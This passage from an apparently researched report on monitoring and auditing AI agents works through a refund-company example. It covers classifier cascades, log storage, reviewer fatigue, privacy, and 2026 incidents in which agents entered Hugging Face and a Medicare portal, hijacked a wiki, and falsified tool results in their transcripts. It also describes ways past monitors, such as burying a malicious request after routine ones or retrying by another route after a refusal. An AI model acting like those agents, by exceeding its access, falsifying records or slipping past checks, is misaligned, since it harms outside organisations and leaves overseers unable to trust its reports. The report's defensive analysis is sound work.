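where a is the cost of the first stage, b the cost of the second and e the share of exchanges that go on to it. In the two-stage system, a was about a third of b, and e was about 0.1. The total is therefore 0.43b, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of it. Escalating even fewer exchanges would save little, so the next saving had to come from a cheaper first stage. Two stages don't explain the whole improvement, because updating the larger classifier alone cut its cost to a third.

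The production system starts with a probe, a small calculation on numbers Claude has already produced while generating its answer. The probe needs almost no computation compared with running another model. At 3.5 percent of the original 23 percent, the overhead is about 0.8 percent, which is consistent with the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

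The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a closer look, not a refusal. But it must miss few harmful cases. If it flags 95 percent of them and the second stage recognises 95 percent of those, the whole system catches about 90 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier in their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

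The saving is no use if the first stage misses too many attacks. The text filter in *Governed MCP* catches only about 13 of 50 attack prompts. This does no harm there, because the filter only removes obvious attacks and a model-based check examines everything else. If the company instead used such a filter to select what the model examines, about 37 of the 50 attacks would never reach the model.

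Developers can adjust how many cases a tool escalates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a system that escalates cases when a lightweight classifier is unsure. Widening the band of uncertainty slows the system down but helps it miss less. In one of its tests, on toxic language, a wider band increased the delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. On most of the other data, accuracy barely changed.

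*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its system makes one plan per task from the trusted objective and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags. If 5 percent of the refund company's calls needed a five-second examination, an average case would have one such call and take five seconds longer, compared with 100 seconds longer if every call were examined.

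Anthropic's savings may not carry over fully to refunds. Its tests used conversations about weapons, whereas a wrong refund can look exactly like a correct one until someone compares it with the delivery record. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't usually have. They would have to use rules or a small separate model as the first stage.

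### How much storage does a full record need?

An agent's record can grow faster than its work. The harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every call, so a tool that stores each request in full stores the early messages many times over. Suppose each model call adds 4 KB of text. For a case of n calls,

full prompts = 4 × n(n + 1) / 2 KB

additions only = 4 × n KB.

| | Full prompts | Additions only |
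|---|---|---|
| One 20-call case | 840 KB | 80 KB |
| 4,000 cases in a day | 3.36 GB | 0.32 GB |
| A year of such days | about 1.2 TB | about 0.12 TB |
| One 200-call case | 80.4 MB | 0.8 MB |

Storing full prompts takes 10.5 times as much space as storing only what is new when an agent makes 20 calls, and about 100 times as much when it makes 200. Long-running agents therefore benefit most from storing only what is new.

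An auditor can rebuild each prompt by joining the additions, as long as the harness only adds text. Once the harness replaces old messages with a summary, joining the additions no longer reproduces the prompt, so the tool should store the full text again at that point. It could also store a 64-character digest of every complete prompt, so that the auditor can check the reconstruction. At 80,000 calls a day, the digests would take about 5 MB.

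An index for searching the record also takes up space. In Dapper, the index that let engineers find traces by service and machine was only 26 percent smaller than the traces. At that ratio, adding an index would increase the company's 0.32 GB to about 0.56 GB.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call makes the data impractically expensive to keep and process. One ordinary hard drive could hold a year of the refund company's full prompts, so storage alone isn't a convincing reason to leave out text. Screenshots, backup copies and much larger fleets of agents would require more storage. Google's sampled traces already came to more than a terabyte a day in 2010.

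### Records lost under load

A tool can be fast because it doesn't wait for each record to be safely stored. Operating systems commonly place audit events in a buffer, a temporary store from which another program collects them. Suppose the buffer holds 8,000 events, the computer produces 12,000 a second and the collector reads 10,000 a second. The buffer fills in four seconds, after which the system has to discard 2,000 events a second or slow down the programs that produce them. A larger buffer takes longer to fill, so it prevents the problem only if the burst of events ends first.

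One way to reduce overhead is to record less. In go-audit, a tool that collects Linux audit events, an error about missing buffer space appears when the computer generates data faster than the tool receives it. The documentation suggests a larger buffer but recommends reducing the amount of data. The tool osquery can also record these events. According to its documentation, it doesn't automatically record network connections when it records processes, because recording them can put considerable load on the computer. However, *EAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) notes that investigating an attack requires logs that faithfully capture all activity and data flows on a machine.

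Event records are most likely to be lost when the computer is busiest, so the missing ones aren't a random sample. If the voucher script opened thousands of price files, the resulting events could crowd out the record of a connection to an unknown server. An attacker could create such a burst deliberately.

An agent's own log can also lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a ledger that several programs wrote to at the same time.

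| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The experiment also left 12 torn lines, fragments that the program reading the ledger skipped without warning. The same system had recorded everything when programs wrote one after another, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. Jing fixed it with a lock, which lets only one program write at a time, and a command that makes the program wait until the operating system has sent the entry to the disk. After the fix, no records went missing in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

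That extra time seems reasonable for a refund. If a normal write took one millisecond, the safer version would add 3.5 milliseconds a call, or 70 milliseconds a case. The 0.73 microseconds in *Governed MCP* is almost certainly too short to include waiting for a disk, so a buyer should ask what has happened to an entry by the time the measurement ends. The harness should also record that it is about to pay before it does so, and record the result afterwards. This means two writes, but if the harness paid first and crashed before writing, the payment would have no entry.

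Searching a ledger can also become slower as it grows. Jing's system originally read the whole file to find one entry. With 50,000 entries, it took 164 milliseconds to find a recent one and 676 to find the oldest. Reading from the end cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. At one entry per call, the refund company would reach 50,000 entries after five hours. If search time kept growing in proportion to the number of entries, finding the oldest would take about 11 seconds after a month. Checking whether an old approval had already been used would then noticeably delay the customer, so the company needs to use an index or start a new file at regular intervals.

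The loss rates come from one author's tests on a single Windows machine, and another ledger might lose nothing or much more. The tests still show that a delay measured with one writer and an empty log is a poor guide to the delay in a busy system.

### When the oversight tool itself fails

Even a fast tool will sometimes be unavailable. When that happens, a fail-closed system stops the agents, while a fail-open one lets them continue. If the refund company's gateway is down for half an hour, failing closed delays about 250 cases, while failing open lets about 5,000 calls through unchecked, including some 200 refunds.

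Google could reasonably let Dapper fail open, switching tracing off as a safety measure, because losing some performance data did less harm than disrupting a search engine. The Dapper team occasionally looked for services whose owners had switched tracing off, and restored it after measuring its actual overhead. Aegis takes the opposite approach to arguments nested too deeply to examine in full. It treats them as suspicious, because an attacker could otherwise hide a command below the depth that Aegis checks.

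If payments fail open, an attacker who can crash the gateway can get past it. If everything fails closed, the same attacker can stop the company's refunds. Short time limits can also stop them without an attack. If the company treated every check slower than Aegis's p99 of 23.1 milliseconds as a failure, about 800 calls a day would fail. A one-second limit would avoid nearly all of these failures and add little delay when the gateway really is down.

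The company can set different rules for different actions. Order searches can continue during an outage if the harness keeps their records locally and sends them later. Payments should wait, because waiting delays the customer by half an hour, whereas the company may never recover a mistaken payment. Payments should also wait if the check works but the ledger can't store the result, for instance because its disk is full. When the gateway returns, the waiting cases should resume gradually, because their combined load could otherwise cause the ledger to lose records.

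## How do limited attention and privacy restrict what a tool should collect and show?

False alarms delay agents and take up reviewers' time. At the 1.2 percent rate that *Auditable Agents* gives for the Aegis gateway, the refund company would get 960 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 32 hours, or a full working day for four people. The test produced only six false alarms, so the true rate could be between about 0.5 and 2.6 percent, and the company might need between two and nine people.

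### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alerts when real faults are rare. The share of alerts that are genuine depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of calls that are actually faulty:

genuine share of alerts = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the share of faulty calls that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless calls that it flags. Suppose 8 of the day's 80,000 calls are faulty and the monitor flags 90 percent of faulty calls. It then raises about 7 correct alerts and 960 false ones, so reviewers clear roughly 130 false alarms for every fault the monitor catches.

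A monitor with fewer false alarms improves this less than one might expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to approve commands in place of the user of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The table applies both sets of rates to the refund company.

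| Faulty calls per day | Genuine share of alerts at 1.2% false alarms, 90% detection | At 0.4% false alarms, 83% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 80 | 7.0% | 17% |
| 800 | 43% | 68% |

The 90 percent detection rate is an assumption. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but a wrong refund is harder to detect than an attack researchers picked as an example. With 8 faulty calls a day, at least half the alerts would be genuine only if the monitor flagged no more than about one in 11,000 harmless calls.

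Reducing false alarms also means missing more dangerous actions. Auto mode's fast first stage flags 8.5 percent of harmless calls and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about the flagged calls, lowers false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. For the refund company, adding the second stage would reduce false alarms from 6,800 a day to 320. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could easily be 10 or 30 percent.

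People may also disagree about which alerts are false. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less. If one manager accepts a ten-euro goodwill payment and another calls it an error, the company can't calculate a false-alarm rate until it has written down whether such payments are errors.

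### Do people still read what they approve?

Claude Code used to ask its users to approve most commands. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

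A better test is to plant a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' failure, since most missed the command even when they had seen few requests.

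The testers were not working on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them. People may take more care with their own company's money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. Its article doesn't include the number of harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar habits among software practitioners, who click through familiar requests and sometimes skip the review when they are short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to approve a refund should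 therefore show the sum, the order and the card, not the name of a payment function.

People don't necessarily read requests more closely when they get fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action, while another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

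| | Decided on every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions approved when asked | 40% | 67% |
| Unwanted actions stopped | 60% | 40% |

The group with rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved more of the unwanted actions. The experiment doesn't explain why. Some participants in that group were not randomly assigned, and 18 actions are too few to tire anyone much. The result is still evidence against the idea that people automatically review requests more carefully when they have fewer to review.

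Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who have used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 percent. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

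But interruptions may have risen even if users watched no more closely, because when nobody checks an agent's actions beforehand, more of its mistakes have to be stopped midway. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), and neither reason shows that they would catch a dangerous action.

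Turan simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. The reviewer handles C requests perfectly, and reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request:

reliability at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If a reviewer's capacity, C, is 25 and each of the refund company's four reviewers clears 240 alerts a day, they would recognise only about 35 percent of the genuine faults among those alerts. In the simulation, a reviewer with this capacity let through 57 percent of dangerous actions when every action needed approval. When 64 percent of actions needed approval, the system as a whole let through 42 percent. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by placing 50 routine requests before a malicious one. This attack succeeded 40 percent of the time under a policy that sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

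Turan assumed the shape of the decline and did not measure it in people, so the advantage of asking less often follows largely from that assumption. The results from Anthropic's planted commands support a decline, but not the assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect.

### What each remedy leaves unseen

Companies have four common ways to reduce the number of decisions that people face.

| Remedy | What people review at the refund company | What they don't see |
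|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Refunds above 200 euros, but no order searches | Harm that builds up from low-risk steps |
| Batching | A plan, or a list of similar refunds | Odd cases within a batch, steps added after approval |
| Review by exception | Only what the monitor flags | Whatever the monitor misses |
| Approval for irreversible actions only | Refunds and emails | Earlier mistakes that make the payment wrong |

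Auto mode sorts actions into risk tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project without one because the user can examine and undo those edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. Srikumar and Nguyen apply the same idea to whole deployments when they advise watching high-stakes agents more closely.

Tiers fail when an agent reaches a forbidden result through permitted steps. If it refunds the 640 euros for the oven in four payments of 160, none exceeds the approval limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such a sequence, and that a full log reveals it only to reviewers willing to reconstruct it. If the company anticipates this particular gap, it can close it by applying the limit to the total refunded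 per order.

Batching replaces many small decisions with one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of an abstract plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin asks once about the plan and again when the code is ready for review. People seem to engage more with plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of them. But a plan to "pay the refund" may not state the amount, and a manager who approves 20 refunds from a list can easily overlook the one that is wrong.

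With review by exception, people see only flagged actions. Auto mode involves them even less. It first returns its refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the task, and it brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry instead of taking two minutes of somebody's time. But an agent may try something forbidden, find an alternative and finish without anyone knowing, so the company should count each agent's refused attempts.

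It should also review some unflagged cases at random. If 8 of each day's 4,000 cases contain a fault, a daily random sample of 50 would find about one every ten days. That is slow, but it can reveal a kind of fault that the monitor always misses.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would still leave the refund company with 7,200 approvals a day (3,200 refunds and 4,000 emails), or 240 hours of work. Anthropic estimates that just 0.8 percent of the tool calls made through its programming interface are irreversible, which would be only 640 calls a day at this company. But nearly half of Anthropic's sample is software engineering, whereas a refund agent sends an email in every case and money in most of them. The company would have to limit approval to large refunds and leave the rest to automatic checks. Even then, the reviewer may see a correct sum on the right card without knowing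 that the agent misread the delivery record six calls earlier.

### What a complete record exposes

A tool should show only as much as staff can attend to, and privacy also limits what it should collect. The two limits are connected, because each of the 960 false alarms takes up a staff member's attention and exposes a harmless customer's case to them.

The record of the kettle case contains the customer's name, address, letter and earlier refunds. Other records may include employees' prompts, such as a manager's question about whether a colleague approves too many claims. A logged script may contain the key to the payment service, so that anyone who can read the log can send money. Chan and colleagues warn that agents' logs may count as personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They add that once agents do many things for people, information about the agents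 might amount to information about those people.

**Redaction** removes or masks sensitive details before storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places redaction in a gateway between agents and their tools, so that developers don't have to modify each agent. Redaction is easy when data has a fixed format. The tool can keep the last four digits of a card number and replace a payment key with a label such as "key 3", because an auditor needs to know which key the agent used but not the key itself. It can also replace a customer's name with the same invented code each time it appears, so that repeated claims by that customer remain visible. Letters are harder to redact. If a filter removes the oven owner's remark about her stolen card as sensitive, nobody can later tell from the record that the agent paid the wrong card.

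**Storing a digest** instead of the letter lets the auditor check a copy of the letter but not recover a lost one. If the customer produces her letter later, the auditor can calculate its digest and confirm that the agent read the same text. Digests also don't protect short values well. There are only 100,000 possible refunds of up to 1,000 euros in whole cents, so an ordinary computer can calculate all their digests in about a second and find the match. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each digest, but then it has to keep the secret for as long as it wants to check the record.

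**Separate access rights** keep all the information but limit who can read it. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the information is from how many records a person may open. A company can provide totals, records without identities, or full records. It can give access to all of them, only those that match an approved search, or single records for which someone gives a compelling reason. At the refund company, the supervisor might see the current step and the last digits of the card, while the accountant might see the amounts under coded names. An investigator could open the letter with a second person's approval, but would then depend on whoever grants access.

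**Retention limits** delete records after a set time, subject to any legal minimum. Some harms take longer than that to appear. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an agent screens and hires job candidates, and its bias might become visible only across many companies' decisions. They conclude that some logs may have to outlast the agent by a significant time. A short retention period therefore protects customers from a later leak but can prevent the company from discovering a slow pattern, such as agents favouring customers who mention lawyers.

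| Measure in the refund example | What an auditor can still establish | What the auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about the stolen card redacted | The agent paid 640 euros to the old card | Whether the customer had asked for a different card |
| Digest stored instead of the letter | Whether a letter produced later is the one the agent read | What the letter said, if nobody else kept it |
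| Access to daily totals only | How much the agents refunded | Which three customers received their money twice |
| Letters and policy texts deleted after 30 days | The amount, date and approver | After six weeks, why the kettle refund was 54 euros and not 60 |
| Live monitoring with no log | Nothing from the tool's own records | Whether anyone approved the oven refund |

### The power of whoever keeps the logs

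Access rights protect customers and employees only if whoever keeps the log respects those rights. Chan and colleagues worry that the companies that run agents, or governments that can demand the companies' data, could use that data to watch people's private activities without good reason. Agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies.

Extending oversight to agents that people run themselves could increase this concentration. One proposal would have companies that rent out computing power check large deployments, but a handful of firms dominate that market and might infer sensitive facts about their customers. Another would have banks and other services reject agents that lack an approved identifier. Users would then feel pressure to choose agents from certified companies, even if those companies logged far more than they needed.

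Chan and colleagues suggest decentralised custody of the data or data trusts, in which users or representatives accountable to them decide how others may use it. The refund company, for example, could encrypt customers' letters so that opening one requires two keys, one held by the company and the other by a consumer organisation. This could also help auditors if the consumer organisation held a copy that the company couldn't alter. However, needing both keys would slow urgent investigations, and a letter would be unreadable if either party lost its key or refused to use it.

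The paper also discusses less demanding options. Free software for agent identifiers would let people identify their own agents without going through a large provider, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites free security certificates. Regulators could require identifiers only for dangerous tools or for larger businesses. Governments and companies could disclose more about what they collect and request. The paper presents these as directions to explore and reports no trials of them.

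### Recording everything or collecting less

The argument for recording everything but showing little is that it is hard to know in advance what an investigator will need. Nobody at the refund company would have listed "the customer's remark about her card" as a required field. A short display solves the problem of limited attention without deleting evidence, and storage is affordable at this scale. Restricting access for privacy can make findings harder to check. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so the estimate that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible depends on Claude's own classifications.

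Keeping the display short does not protect privacy, because thieves can steal any stored data, a court can order its disclosure, and a new manager can use it to rank employees. Even deletion can be less complete than it sounds. Chan and colleagues found that Google's "no-logging" option for language models kept logs for 72 hours.

More data doesn't always improve the check either. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. When Anthropic added the missing text, the classifier performed worse on dangerous actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced it. But the restriction also prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent looked up the name of a job it tries to delete or made it up. A refund monitor with the same restriction couldn't compare the refund amount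 with the order.

The better choice depends on the field. Collecting less is clearly better for payment keys, because logging them creates a serious risk and does not help an audit. It is better to record the amount, order, masked card number, approver and times, which reveal little about the customer and settle most disputes about money. As a compromise, the company could keep the letters encrypted and separate from the other fields for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and longer only for cases already under investigation. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it when designing the log's format. Doing this early is far easier than searching a year of unstructured text for every customer's address.

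## How quickly were the agent incidents of 2026 noticed, and could they be reconstructed?

In 2026, several AI companies' agents entered systems or exposed data they weren't meant to touch. One victim noticed within days but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible, which is a failure of auditability. Visibility failed in another case, where the evidence was in a log for weeks before anyone looked.

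A better tool can shorten the delay in noticing, which is the time between an agent's act and a person recognising it. The delay in disclosing, from then until those affected hear about it, depends mostly on what people decide.

| Case | Act | Who noticed, and when | Those affected learned of it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | They noticed it themselves, and learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
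| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | OpenAI staff, weeks before publication | Unclear | 4 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta's internal agent | March | Unclear who, after two hours | Unclear | Unclear |

### Alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

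Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, AI agents broke into part of its production systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security signals, and it discovered the intrusion through a correlation between several of them.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the agents' first command on those systems to 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came 46 hours later, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Faster paging might have brought an earlier response that weekend, although Hugging Face's disclosure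 doesn't give the time of the first alert.

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. Its report lists these signals:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | Unusual network scanning | Staff traced it to a test and to the message board, but advised that the test could continue |
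| 5 July | An internal server had failed after heavy agent activity | Staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests that day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so a faster display would not have solved this. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring agents that contact each other without permission to stop until someone has explained why they did so.

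The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Most of the damage that this alert could still prevent therefore depended on how long people took to decide, not on how current the display was.

### How the two companies identified the agents

Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it didn't know which model had powered the attack. The company could tell from its records what the agents did, but not who was responsible for them.

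Comparing evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

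An agent identifier like the one Chan and colleagues propose would probably not have helped, because the agents were using other people's credentials. Details that both companies had recorded independently did help. A fuller record at Hugging Face might have led to OpenAI sooner, but only if someone had recognised the server's name.

### Reconstructing the intrusion

Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

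The later timeline quoted by Schneier covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. Hugging Face took them from the agents' logs on an outside computing service and matched them with its own platform's logs. According to the timeline, these are the actions the company could recover, so the total may be higher.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They worked from a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

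The investigators could also trace how agents delegated work. One agent sent about 10 percent of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent, some of it through other agents. A list of each agent's own tool calls would not have shown this chain.

They also tested how complete their data was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which were also in the first set. They then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that agents in the data wrote well over 95 percent of the messages, but that the data recorded a little over 90 percent of the activity because some transcripts had gaps. This check can't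 detect agents that communicated only through other services.

Several weaknesses remain in the record:

- **Times:** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators had to estimate these, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At eight bytes each, timestamps for the refund company's 80,000 daily calls would take up less than a megabyte.
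- **False entries:** About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified in places. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but a subtle falsification would be harder to detect.
- **Late copying:** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to its systems. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

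OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate tool histories, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different logs or different runs, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. A hash chain would not resolve the discrepancy, because it preserves false entries too.

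The record was also too long for people to read. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, these transcripts would take one person reading 240 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors that the investigators noticed only later. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

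OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed signals relies on what the company said.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a website for Australian Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, so the agent gained access on 19 June instead of 18 June.

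| Event | Date | Days since the act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff see the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
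| The prime minister's office hears of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
| The government announces it | 24 September | 97 |

The incident went unnoticed for up to 54 days. OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before telling the agency, a delay that no monitoring tool would have shortened. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

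The first delay was a failure of visibility at both ends. OpenAI had kept enough records for a later review to find the act, but nobody noticed it at the time. An alert would have helped more than a faster display, because probably nobody was watching the screen of an agent doing research among huge numbers of test runs.

Services Australia also had logs, which its staff searched after the email to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had reported. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without that email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health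 statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

Late discovery can be expensive. By early October, the review that uncovered the case was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, using around 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The search was possible only because OpenAI had kept the data.

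### Cases with less public evidence

OpenAI's agents used the German wiki, a website for software developers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. An alert on unusual volume could easily have caught this. The researchers didn't need OpenAI's logs to reconstruct the pages, because the wiki had kept its own record.

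According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after a Reuters report about the hijacked site. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, cites unnamed employees who said they had known about it for weeks. If they are right, visibility was adequate by then, and the remaining delay was in disclosing the incident.

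Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Without the date on which Anthropic first noticed the breaches, we can't tell how long it took to notice them and how long it then took to disclose them. The disclosure shows that some evidence survived, but it isn't clear whether an earlier alert or a fuller record would have made a difference. In October, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. The strength of that finding depends on what share of its agents' activity Anthropic searched.

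The Meta case has the shortest known delay. Srikumar and Nguyen write that an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before it was caught, but they don't say who caught it or how. Two hours is long enough to copy the data, so an alert might have limited the harm if a monitor could recognise the exposure. A fuller record could show who opened the data during those two hours, but it is unclear whether Meta had one.

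Alerts can also protect the record itself. According to OpenAI's status page (OpenAI, 2026), a software change in November 2025 caused some events to disappear from its customer audit logs. The company learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. It had no alert for a drop in events, and a separate fault had disrupted its other monitoring. This wasn't an agent incident, but anyone investigating an agent through those logs might have mistaken the missing events for inactivity.

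### What the companies changed

OpenAI's main change is to extend monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool calls, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on agents that write code inside the company and paid less attention to research tests. It does not say when it will reach this goal or what share of workloads it covers so far, and it will need a complete list of them to know when it has succeeded.

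The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers, and on tools to stop all tests of one kind at once. New sensors will monitor individual machines, and automated probes will test whether the controls work.

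The half-hour limit on decisions directly addresses the failure of 27 June, because doubt now leads to a pause. It would also have mattered on 19 July, when the secrets were read more than two and a half hours after the alert. But two successive 30-minute periods are still too long for some acts. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after its internal settings first leaked. In such cases, the monitor would have to react to earlier signs.

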